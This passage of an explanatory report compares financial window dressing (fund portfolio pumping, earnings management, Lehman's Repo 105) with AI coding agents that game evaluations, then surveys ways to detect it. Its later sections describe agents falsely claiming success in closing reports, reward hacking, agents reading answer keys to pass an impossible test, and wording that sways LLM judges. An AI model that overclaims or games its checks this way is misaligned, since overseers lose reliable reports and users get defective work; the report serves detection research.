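According to Duong and Meschke, portfolio pumping by mutual funds increased between 1997 and 2001 and then fell sharply. They think the most likely causes of the fall were attention from academics and journalists, which led investors to complain, and enforcement by the SEC. Many things changed in the stock market after 2001, so the timing alone can't prove that scrutiny was the cause.

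Some managers seem to have found less conspicuous methods. In *Portfolio pumping in mutual fund families*, Wang (2024) found that at quarter-ends, managers of a company's less successful funds bought stocks that its star fund already held. The star funds involved showed inflated returns after 2002, by which time the SEC had tightened its regulation of pumping. A regulator who checked only the star manager's orders would have missed these trades. Kim found that managers pumping for a better star rating had largely moved from quarter-ends to less prominent month-ends.

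As of 2026, US mutual funds report their holdings for every month to the SEC, but the public sees only one month's list per quarter (Alston & Bird, 2026). In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made every month's holdings public after 60 days. In April 2025 it gave larger fund groups until November 2027 to comply and smaller ones until May 2028.

The SEC has since proposed to drop monthly publication. Its *Proposed Amendments to Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026) would have funds publish their holdings only for the third month of each quarter, still with a 60-day delay. The SEC is concerned that outsiders could use more frequent lists to trade in ways that raise a fund's costs. But a quarterly list also lets a manager dress the portfolio for one known date and undo the changes afterwards. Monthly lists would make this more expensive, because the manager would have to trade three times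 as often or hold the winners for longer. The SEC can already compare the three months, and a portfolio that fills up with winners only in the third would stand out.

Hedge funds disclose less. Investment managers with $100 million or more in stocks, including many that run hedge funds, must file a quarterly list of those stocks, according to PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025). Many private-fund advisers also send regulators a more detailed report, Form PF, which *The SEC and CFTC Pushed Amended Form PF Compliance* (2026) describes as confidential. Regulators expanded that form in 2024 but have repeatedly postponed the changes, most recently to July 2027. They may remove some of the changes before then, according to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026).

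## How do companies and banks manage what is visible at period end?

A fund's value depends on market prices, which its managers can move only a little, but a company's profit depends partly on its managers' estimates and on when they decide to spend and sell. Listed US companies report profit every quarter, and investors, lenders and boards compare it with simple targets, such as zero, last year's figure or analysts' forecasts. Earnings management means using accounting choices or the timing of business decisions to move reported profit towards such a target.

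### Two ways to hide a bad year

Accrual management changes when the accounts record income and costs, without changing how the business operates. In real earnings management, managers change the operations, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) uses an imaginary company to compare the two methods. The company normally sells $100 of goods, spends $60 and earns $40. One year its sales drop to $90, so its true profit is $30, but its managers want to report the usual $40.

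The managers could keep this year's profit at $40 by changing an estimate. The company sells on credit and has to guess how much of the money it is owed will never be paid. If the managers lower that guess by $10, reported expenses fall to $50. The customers still don't pay, so the missing $10 appears in next year's expenses and profit falls to $30.

The managers could instead cancel $10 of advertising. Profit again stays at $40, but fewer customers come the following year, so sales drop by $15 and profit falls to $25.

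| Managers' choice | Year before | Bad year | Next year | Each of the two years after | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the true profit | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 190 |
| Lower the bad-debt estimate | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 190 |
| Cut advertising | 40 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 185 |

The estimate delays the bad news by a year, while the advertising cut also destroys $5 of profit. Gerakos and colleagues assume that the company was spending the right amount on advertising to begin with, so a cut of $R$ loses more in sales than it saves:

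$$\text{lost sales} = R\,(1 + \gamma R)$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, a cut of $10 loses $15 of sales, and a cut of $20 loses $40.

A discount can have the same effect. Suppose a machine costs $60 to make, and a company sells it for $90 in December when it could have sold it for $100 in January. This year's profit rises by $30 and next year's falls by $40. The effect of research cuts can take much longer to show up, because the products the company failed to develop might not have gone on sale for years.

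### Too few small losses

Outsiders can't see what a company would have reported without these choices, but they can compare thousands of companies. If managers turn small losses into small profits, unusually few companies should report a loss just below zero and unusually many should report a profit just above it. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found this pattern, which researchers call the kink. It also found unusually few small decreases in profit and unusually many small increases.

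Their test divides companies into narrow intervals by profit and assumes that each interval should contain about as many companies as the average of its two neighbours. For the interval just below zero, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{N_{-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(N_{-2} + N_{1})}{s}$$

where $N_{-1}$ is the number of companies in that interval, $N_{-2}$ and $N_{1}$ are the numbers in the intervals on either side, and $s$ is the standard error of the difference. Suppose that among 5,000 companies, 100 have losses in the second interval below zero, 60 in the first, and 140 have profits in the first interval above. One would expect 120 small losses, so 60 are missing, and $z$ is about −5.6. In real US data for 1991, Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, calculated almost the same value, −5.61.

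Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, used quarterly reports from 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996. They counted how many companies reported each number of cents of profit per share, and measured how sharply the count changed from one cent to the next. Their statistic compares the change at a target with the changes at ten nearby points:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{change at the target} - \text{average change nearby}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes nearby}}$$

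The value was 6.61 for matching the same quarter of the previous year, 5.63 for meeting analysts' average forecast and 4.36 for earning at least one cent a share. At the nearby points, it never reached 2. (For forecasts they used a variant of the test, because reports cluster around the forecast anyway.)

Making a profit seemed to matter most to managers, because the jump at one cent appeared whether or not the company met the other two targets. The jump at last year's figure appeared only among profitable companies, and the jump at the forecast only among companies that met both of the other targets.

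If some companies reach a profit target by borrowing from the next year's profit, they should do worse in that year. Degeorge and colleagues compared companies that had just matched or beaten last year's annual profit, by up to four cents a share, with companies that had missed it by one to five cents. In the following year, profit rose by a median of 8 cents in the first group and 13 cents in the second. The gap was larger around zero profit, where the increases were 10 and 35 cents. Without earnings management, companies that did slightly better one year would have no obvious reason to improve less the next.

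The comparison doesn't show how much profit the successful companies had taken from later periods. Some of those that missed may have deliberately moved profit into the following year, which would also widen the gap between the two groups.

### Why managers stop at the line

Degeorge and colleagues explain both kinds of behaviour with a two-year model. A manager gains 1 for each unit of reported profit, plus a bonus of 10 for at least matching the previous year's profit. True profit varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 10. Adding $M$ units to this year's profit takes $e^M - 1$ from next year's, so adding one unit costs 1.7, two cost 6.4 and three cost 19.1.

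In this example, a manager who is short of the target by up to about 2.2 units does best to borrow exactly enough to reach it. With a larger shortfall, borrowing is no longer worthwhile, and the manager does better to push some profit into next year, because the bonus is already lost and a worse result now sets a lower target. Accountants call this taking a big bath. A manager slightly above the target also holds some profit back.

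A threshold can therefore lead managers to understate results as well as overstate them. The reward for reaching a threshold also explains why company profits bunch around their targets while mutual funds' returns don't bunch around the S&P 500, since beating that index brings a fund no special reward.

### Could the data create the kink?

Researchers usually divide profit by market value so they can compare large and small companies. In *Earnings Management?*, Durtschi and Easton (2005) argued that this scaling and the way researchers select companies affect the shape of the data around zero. When they counted companies by unscaled profit, in intervals of $100,000, the kink at zero disappeared.

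*Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) replies that one interval can't suit every company. A manager at a company worth $7.5 million, the median in the smallest quarter of the paper's sample, may be unable to shift profit by close to $100,000. At a company worth $2 billion, $100,000 is trivial, and a manager might turn a loss several times that size into a profit. Small companies also report most of the profits and losses close to zero, so they dominate the unscaled chart.

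Burgstahler and Chuk kept profit in dollars but used interval widths from $20,000 for the smallest companies to $2.5 million for the largest. The kink returned in the three groups of larger companies. The result was unclear for the smallest companies because their profits naturally cluster near zero.

Degeorge and colleagues had identified a different problem with scaling. Companies round profit per share to the nearest cent, and a rounded zero stays zero when divided, which can create a false cluster at zero. They suspect that scaling exaggerated the dip in Burgstahler and Dichev's chart of profit changes. Their own tests used unscaled cents per share and still found a jump at all three targets.

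Smaller jumps also appear at round numbers. Burgstahler and Chuk found unusually many companies at nine of the ten multiples of ten cents a share up to $1.00, with an especially clear jump at $1.00. Scaling can't explain these jumps because the figures weren't scaled.

Taxes might explain part of the kink at zero, because they shrink profits towards zero but usually shrink losses less, much as performance fees reduce hedge funds' gains. But taxes would not produce a jump at last year's profit.

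The evidence that managers cause the jump at analysts' forecasts is weaker, because analysts can also adjust their forecasts. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, attribute about 66% of that imbalance to strategic behaviour by analysts, who don't revise their forecasts enough. Managers sometimes encourage low forecasts. Degeorge and colleagues recount a magazine story in which Bill Gates and Microsoft's finance chief gave analysts a bleak account of the company's future, then congratulated each other on lowering expectations.

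Some accounting scholars remain sceptical of the whole literature. Gerakos and colleagues cite Ray Ball, who doubts that earnings management is widespread, because auditors have far better information than academics and apparently don't detect it. They also note that no strong evidence links the kink to accrual choices. The kink is good evidence that many managers care about these targets, but it doesn't show which companies manipulated their profits or how.

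### After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 following an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened audits and made senior executives personally certify their company's accounts. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found a kink at zero in annual profits in all but one of the years from 1976 to 2002, and in none from 2003 to 2012.

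Chardonnens and colleagues think the timing is partly an illusion. During the dotcom boom, many companies with almost no sales went public. Their losses were small relative to their huge market values, so these companies filled the gap just below zero without any change in how other managers behaved.

The table shows how the number of small losses differed from the number a smooth curve would predict, after Chardonnens and colleagues removed companies with less than $2 million in sales.

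| Year | Small losses compared with the expected number |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 68% fewer |
| 1997 | 39% fewer |
| 2000 | 7% fewer |
| 2002 | 41% fewer |
| 2006 | 5% fewer |
| 2010 | 41% fewer |
| 2019 | 29% more |

The numbers vary a lot from year to year, but the decline began in the 1990s, too early for the Act to have caused all of it. One possible cause is a 1995 change at the New York Stock Exchange that let companies stay listed despite losses if they were large enough in other ways. Profits had previously been important for staying listed. If that change mattered, removing a threshold reduced gaming at least as effectively as policing it did. Chardonnens and colleagues say they can't establish the cause.

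The European Union tightened its own audit rules in 2006 and again in 2014, but Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found in *Kinked accounting?* that the kink among European companies remained stable through 2019. They suggest that the American law may have worked better because it was stricter about internal controls and executives' personal responsibility. Cultural attitudes to uncertainty could also play a part.

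The kink also persisted in American quarterly reports, according to *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025). Auditors must check annual accounts but not quarterly ones. Before the Act, the kink was larger in quarterly figures than in annual ones, and it shrank less afterwards.

### Giving up value to meet a target

Many managers admit that they would harm their business a little to report the right profit figure. In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, cited by Burgstahler and Chuk, about 80% of American finance executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. In a later survey that Burgstahler and Chuk also cite, 99.4% of finance chiefs believed that at least some companies manage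 their earnings.

Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looked in company accounts for the behaviour that people describe in surveys. Companies that reported small annual profits showed unusual patterns in their operations, consistent with discounts, cuts to optional spending and overproduction. He checked whether these could be sensible responses to business conditions, and concluded that an effort to avoid reporting losses explained the evidence better.

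Overproduction raises reported profit because an accounting rule spreads a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. If fixed costs are $1,000 and the factory makes and sells 100 machines, each machine is assigned $10. If it makes 125 and sells 100, each is assigned only $8. This year's accounts then include $800 of fixed costs, and the other $200 is included in the recorded value of the 25 unsold machines. Profit rises by $200 although the company has sold nothing extra. If the factory sells another 100 machines next year but makes only 75, that year's accounts will include $1,200 of fixed costs.

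Stricter accounting rules may push managers towards real earnings management. *Discontinuities in earnings and earnings change distributions after J-SOX implementation* cites research showing that accrual management declined in the United States after 2002 while real earnings management increased. If stricter rules caused this shift, they partly replaced a harmless-looking distortion with one that damages the business.

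Gerakos and colleagues found signs of both accrual management and real changes to operations among companies with suspicious annual profits, but only of accrual management among companies that had just met a fourth-quarter forecast. Operations take time to change, so managers who discover a shortfall in the last weeks of a quarter will find it much easier to change an estimate.

### Bonuses and sales quotas

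Pay rules can give managers a reason to raise or lower reported profit. A typical bonus plan pays nothing below a minimum profit and nothing extra above a maximum. Suppose these limits are $100 million and $200 million. A manager heading for $210 million gains nothing from the last $10 million and might save it for next year. At $95 million, the same manager has a strong reason to find another $5 million or more. At $40 million, the bonus is out of reach, so the manager may benefit from recording as many costs as possible now.

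Degeorge and colleagues report that Healy's 1985 study of bonus plans found managers more likely to choose accounting that lowered profit when the plan's upper or lower limit applied, and accounting that raised it when they were between the limits. A later study by Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan confirmed that managers held profit back at the upper limit, but found no sign that they did so below the lower one. The evidence is therefore stronger for saving profit at the top than for big baths at the bottom.

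Sales quotas give a much larger group of employees a reason to care about dates. Oyer found that manufacturers' sales surged at the end of the financial year. Companies end their financial years in different months, so he could separate the effect of the deadline from seasonal patterns such as Christmas shopping.

Ian Larkin's 2014 study, *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how much such deadlines cost a large business software vendor. Its salespeople earned a higher commission rate the more they sold, and their sales totals reset to zero each quarter.

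Suppose, using simpler, invented rates, that the commission is 5% on the first $1 million sold in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million would earn $150,000 by closing another $1 million deal today, but only $50,000 by closing it as the first deal of next quarter. Even after giving the customer a 20% discount, the salesperson would earn $120,000 by closing today, while the employer would lose $200,000 of revenue to get the same sale a little earlier.

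Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal. He estimated that the mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. He also found that sensible decisions by the company to charge different customers different prices did not explain the pattern.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Banks have less reason to move a sale by a few weeks, but investors and regulators closely watch how much banks have borrowed. Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, used a method called Repo 105 to make its borrowing look smaller before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Anton Valukas, the examiner in its bankruptcy case, described the method in a 2010 report.

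In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon at a slightly higher price. Although the contract calls this a sale, it works like a loan. The bank therefore keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the cash as debt. Repo 105 differed as follows:

1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash it received.
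2. Because of the extra $5, Lehman used an accounting rule that let it record a sale. The securities left its balance sheet, and no new debt appeared.
3. Lehman used the $100 to pay off other debts, so both its assets and its debts shrank.
4. It reported its balance sheet as it stood at the end of the quarter.
5. A few days later it borrowed money, bought the securities back and paid the interest. The assets and the debts returned.

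Lehman's preferred measure of borrowing was net leverage, the ratio of its assets, excluding some low-risk ones, to the owners' stake in the company. At the end of May 2008 it reported about $328 billion of assets counted this way and a stake of about $27 billion, for a ratio of 12.1. The ratio would have been 13.9 if Repo 105 had not temporarily removed another $50 billion of assets.

| Quarter ending | Assets removed with Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
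|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman was also selling assets permanently in 2008, so part of the improvement was real. But Lehman had to take back the securities it moved through Repo 105, and its financial controller told Valukas that the transactions had "no substance". Lehman paid more for Repo 105 than for an ordinary repo to make its balance sheet look better on four days a year, and it did not tell investors.

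### Banks that shrink on reporting dates

Banks can also reduce their quarter-end borrowing without disguising anything, by lending less for a few days. Benjamin Munyan's 2015 paper *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market* examined a large US market in which banks borrow through repos. At each quarter-end, banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion, about a tenth of the market, and soon came back. Munyan's explanation is that many foreign regulators judged banks on quarter-end figures, whereas American banks had to report averages.

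Regulators also require extra capital from globally systemic banks, whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. Under the international rules, each bank gets a score based on its size, complexity, links to other banks and similar measures, mostly taken at year end. A bank that scores 230 to 329 must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and one that scores 330 to 429 must hold 2%.

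Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-adjusted assets and a score of 335. It needs $10 billion of extra capital. If it lowers its score to 325 on the last day of the year, it needs only $7.5 billion. The requirement applies for a full year, beginning about two years after the measurement date.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues at the European Central Bank found in a 2019 study, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year end, which lowered their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower systemic-importance score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, which a general slowdown in late December would not explain.

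American banks seem to do something similar with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on things like interest rates. Berry, Khan and Rezende found in a 2020 Federal Reserve note that the largest US banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by reducing the total face value of their derivatives. This may make a bank look safer than it was for most of the year. It can also hurt customers, because several large banks cut back the same services in the same week.

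### When is gaming most likely?

A known date makes all of this possible. The foreign banks in Munyan's study knew which day counted, and so did Larkin's salespeople.

A threshold is less essential, since fund managers near the top of the rankings inflated their returns without one. But a threshold affects who games the evaluation and by how much. Companies just short of zero have the most to gain from a small adjustment, and a bank with a score of 335 has more reason to shrink than one with a score of 380.

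Companies and banks use the easiest methods first. A manager can change a bad-debt estimate in an afternoon, and a bank can let a short-term loan expire. This is probably why the banks with flexible balance sheets shrank most at period end.

For gaming to work, the harm must also appear after the evaluation, and the gaming is harder to notice if the harm appears slowly. Unpaid bills may take a year to come to light, and by then they look like ordinary bad luck. Lehman's transactions reversed within days, so daily balance sheets would have made them obvious. They stayed hidden because outsiders saw its balance sheet for only four days a year.

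A coding agent can face all of these conditions when a reviewer reads only its closing report. The agent knows when the report is due, the reviewer either accepts or rejects the work, claiming success takes less effort than another hour of testing, and users may not find the defects for weeks. If agents respond to a pass mark as company managers do, they are likely to overclaim most when their work falls just short, and less when it has clearly failed. But this prediction assumes that large distortions are harder to make than small ones. That is true for a manager who has to get the accounts past an auditor, but an agent can write "all tests pass" as easily after fifty failures as after one.

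## How can manufactured moments be detected?

Researchers didn't know what any manager intended, but they still found signs that funds, companies and banks had polished their results for reporting dates. Developers can compare an agent's behavior in the same ways, often with better data because software can log everything the agent does. For an agent, the "judged moment" is the part of a run that the evaluator overweights, usually the closing report.

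### Does the work come undone afterwards?

Inflated fund prices fell back on the next trading day. Similarly, an agent's work may look finished when the agent reports on it but need repairs soon after. To test for this, developers need a record of what happened after each report, such as reverted changes, newly failing tests and user complaints.

A drop in quality proves little by itself, because quality may fall whenever an agent finishes one piece of work and starts another. Developers should therefore compare reviewed milestones with similar ones that nobody reviewed:

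$$\text{reversal} = (q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}})_{\text{reviewed}} - (q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}})_{\text{unreviewed}}$$

Suppose the steps just before a review average 7.5 marks and those just after it average 5.5, a drop of 2.0. Around unreviewed milestones, the average drops from 6.4 to 6.0, or by 0.4. The reversal is the difference between the two drops, 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 marks.

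False claims can leave this kind of trail. When users challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, Yang and colleagues found that dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and running time. But their cases include only problems that users noticed, and the reversal test also misses problems that users don't notice. It misses slow damage and shifted effort too, because early steps that the agent neglected don't get worse after the report.

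### Does the report match the record?

Agarwal and colleagues compared the holdings a fund disclosed with the return it earned. Developers can similarly check an agent's closing report against its log by splitting the report into separate claims and counting those that the log contradicts or fails to support.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to automatically check a report against the record of the work that led up to it. The tool is not given the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims, labels each one faithful or unfaithful, and gives its evidence and reasons. Its checks follow the researchers' four categories of false claims. For example, it checks whether a passing test concerned the same version of the software as the report.

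For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The 12.64-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49.

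In one case, FaithDetector detected that a list described as having "infinite scroll" had a "Load more" button instead. In another, it wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it was there.

The sample limits how far these results apply. The sessions came from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and sessions with abandoned work may be missing. The researchers left out claims they could not settle from the records. They warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's.

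A report can pass this test and still mislead. The report on the password-reset job was true, but it mentioned the expired links in only half a line. So developers also need to check whether the report covers everything the user asked for.

A judge that reads the whole trajectory may not check the agent's final reply against it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and added one fault to each copy. In 50 copies, the fault was an invented promise at the end of the reply, such as a claim, unsupported by the record, to have cancelled a subscription. A small Qwen model, instructed to check every step, flagged only nine of the 50. Eight of those nine contained the same sentence, an apology that mentioned a voucher.

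The agent's log may also leave out important evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a model could identify reward hacking in 40 runs from the task, the trajectory and the outcome, without seeing records of how the grader had produced the reward. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

### Do scores bunch just above the pass mark?

Developers can count how many runs score in each narrow band. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and, out of 1,000 runs, 60 score 66 or 67, 30 score 68 or 69, and 90 score 70 or 71. The bands on either side of 68–69 average 75 runs, so 45 runs seem to be missing just below the pass mark. Burgstahler and Dichev's test, developed for company profits, gives a $z$ of about −5.8 for this gap, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

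Scores can bunch just above the pass mark for innocent reasons. An agent may work until it passes and then stop, as the user wanted, or a judge that knows the pass mark is 70 may round up a 69. Developers can check by regrading the runs with a judge that doesn't know the pass mark and by running hidden tests on the work. If the bunching disappears under the new judge, the old judge probably caused it. If it remains, but runs just above the mark do no better on the hidden tests than runs just below it, the agent may be gaming the score.

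A lack of bunching in scores near the pass mark is weak evidence of honesty. Mutual funds' returns did not bunch around the S&P 500, even though managers inflated them. An agent can also claim complete success after a bad failure and score far above the pass mark.

### Does the pattern grow with the incentive?

Researchers in finance had to look for firms that happened to have more to gain, but developers can change an agent's incentives themselves. For example, they can tell the agent in some runs that the reviewer will read only the report, and in others that the reviewer will read the whole log. They can then compare the quality of the work, the number of false claims and the effort spent on the report.

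A reader who sees only the report needs more detail, so a longer report is not suspicious in itself. Worse work or more false claims would be better evidence of gaming. The test can fail if the agent doesn't believe what it is told about the reviewer.

Gaming does not always grow in proportion to the incentive. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a judge that added a bonus when an answer used a chosen shortcut, such as praising itself. In one setting, where the shortcut was a particular layout, it took about 140 training steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Comparing only those three speeds might suggest that the bonus had no effect. Developers should therefore include a condition in which the striking or final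 moment gets no extra weight.

### Running and grading the same task again

Several other tests are possible because an agent can repeat a task and a judge can grade the same run many times, whereas a fund manager can't repeat a quarter.

Developers can replace the closing message with a plain one that states the same facts, then grade the run again. The actions have not changed, so any difference in the score comes from the wording. This is fairer than removing the message, which can remove information the judge needs.

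Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success. The judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. This shows that the judges were vulnerable, but not that any agent had learned to exploit them. To show that, developers would need to see the agent's original wording affect the verdicts more as the agent trains.

Developers can also extend the test that moves a misread contract to different places in a run. Suppose the agent's best review of a contract deserves 9 marks and its worst 3. The judge grades the run once with the best review last and the worst first, then again with the two swapped. The difference between the scores is

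$$S_{\text{best last}} - S_{\text{best first}} = (w_{\text{last}} - w_{\text{first}})(9 - 3)$$

If the difference is 0.6 marks, the last position has 0.1 more weight than the first. This measures only the judge's bias. To test the agent, developers would give it the contracts in random order and see whether it consistently does better work on whichever one comes last. Most coding tasks can't be reordered this way because later steps depend on earlier ones.

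Developers can also have graders assess each step blind. The graders see one step with enough context to understand it, but not its position, the agent's commentary or the final result. Developers then compare the average step grade with the overall grade.

The plain average is not always the right standard. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) compared pairs of trajectories that diverged at one step and found that some steps mattered far more than others. When developers know the true weights $v_t$, they should use them. Blind graders may also undervalue a step that looks odd but helps later.

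Developers can hide from an agent when it will be evaluated. They might tell it to expect twenty contracts to review, but stop it without warning after twelve. If its last review is usually better when it knows the end is coming, it may be saving its effort for the moment it expects to be judged.

In coding tasks, developers can hide some of the tests from the agent, but this may not be enough. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found LLM judges much more effective than hidden tests at detecting it. Those judges read the agent's code, not its account of the work.

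An impossible test can give even clearer evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test case that was accidentally impossible to pass honestly. Some agents passed it, which showed that they had read the answer key.

### A gap that grows during training

The following numbers are invented. A developer saves a copy of an agent every 200 training steps and gives each copy the same 200 tasks. These tasks are not used in training, and the steps within each one are roughly equal in importance. A judge grades each run as a whole, and blind graders mark its steps. The judge then grades the run again with its closing message replaced by a plain one.

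| Training step | Overall grade | Blind step average | Gap | Overall grade with plain message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 400 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 600 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| 800 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 |

The gap of 0.4 at the start may only mean that the overall judge is more generous than the blind graders. Over the first 200 training steps, both grades rise by 0.7, so the agent is probably improving. The warning sign appears from step 400 to step 800, when the overall grade rises by another 0.9 while the step average falls by 0.4.

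The last column shows that the original message adds 0.1 to the grade at the start and 1.2 at the end, so wording accounts for 1.1 of the 1.6 marks by which the gap has grown. The other 0.5 could come from shifting effort towards the steps that the judge overweights.

The developer should also check that the change isn't noise. If the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 2 marks across the 200 tasks, its standard error is $2/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.14 marks. Growth of 1.6 marks is far too large to be chance, but growth of 0.2 could be.

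Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made a similar comparison with real models, using two judges instead of two ways of grading. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge graded the same answers to medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. They look only at whether the scores diverge, not at the size of the gap, because a judge that is always too generous would produce a constant gap. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the model changes. Blind graders have the same weakness, so people should check some of their grades at early and late checkpoints.

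The graders should also be able to catch flaws that the training judge misses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges using a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original.

A short trial may end before the gaming starts. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, shortcuts based on particular words or blessings took hold after 68 to 116 training steps, but self-praise took 460 to 478. The researchers dated the start of gaming to the point when the gap between scores with and without the bonus was growing and the shortcut was appearing more often in high-scoring answers. Developers could similarly wait for both a widening gap and more false claims before concluding that an agent is gaming its judge.

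### Innocent peaks

Good work often peaks at the end. People and agents may speed up near a deadline, a program's parts come together only in the last steps, and a clear summary helps the reader. Evaluators can separate these causes from gaming by using a suitable comparison group.

| Innocent explanation | Compare with | Result that would suggest gaming |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline concentrates effort | The same agent and deadline, with every step graded equally | The late peak is larger when the ending has extra weight |
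| Integration comes last | Sound runs of the same task by agents not trained on the score | Early steps are worse than in those runs |
| The summary is useful | The same run with a plain summary of the same facts | The original earns a higher grade without helping readers find problems |
| New work begins after the review | Similar milestones that nobody reviewed | Quality drops further after reviewed milestones |

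*AgentLens* (2026) compares the mix of activities in the early, middle and late parts of a coding run with a reference profile for the task, which offers a way to make the comparison for integration. A burst of testing at the end would not look suspicious if the reference profile also has one.

Researchers can sometimes choose a setting where the innocent explanation doesn't apply. *Window Dressing in Mutual Funds: New Evidence* (Chowdary and Banerjee, 2017) studied Indian funds, which had no tax reason to sell losing stocks before a reporting date. The contract task is a similar setting for agents because it has no integration step.

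Automated detectors also do better when they can compare sessions. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 artificial coding sessions. GPT-5.2's detection score rose from 45% when it read sessions one at a time to 63% when it read them in groups. Models also identified the type of hack more accurately when most sessions in a group contained no hack. Late in training, every run may contain the same trick, so each group should include runs from early checkpoints.

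Detectors need to be tested on correct runs as well as faulty ones. Mohammadi added four kinds of fault to copies of correct runs without changing the agent's final reply. A judge shown only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty copies, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so it had not detected the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate of alarms on the originals from the rate on the faulty copies.

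Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of one judge's alarms would be correct. Another judge, which checked every step, raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but with so few runs its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of its alarms would be correct.

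Testing many runs also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, it will flag about 50 out of 1,000 even if none were gamed. If it flags 120, roughly 40% of those may be false alarms, so a flag is a reason to look more closely at a run, not proof that the agent gamed it. Chowdary and Banerjee corrected for these false alarms when they tested 17,704 fund disclosures.

### Evading a known test

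Chowdary and Banerjee also found a way to evade Agarwal and colleagues' return gap, which compares the return on a fund's disclosed portfolio with the fund's actual return. Suppose a manager buys recent winners just before the reporting date, which widens the gap by three percentage points. If the market has risen, the manager can also narrow the gap by three points by moving into safer stocks, which rose less. The effects of the two kinds of window dressing cancel out, so the return gap doesn't reveal either.

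Their solution is to calculate the gap for each day and see what it moves with:

$$\text{gap}_t = \alpha + \beta_M M_t + \beta_S S_t + \beta_V V_t + \beta_W W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

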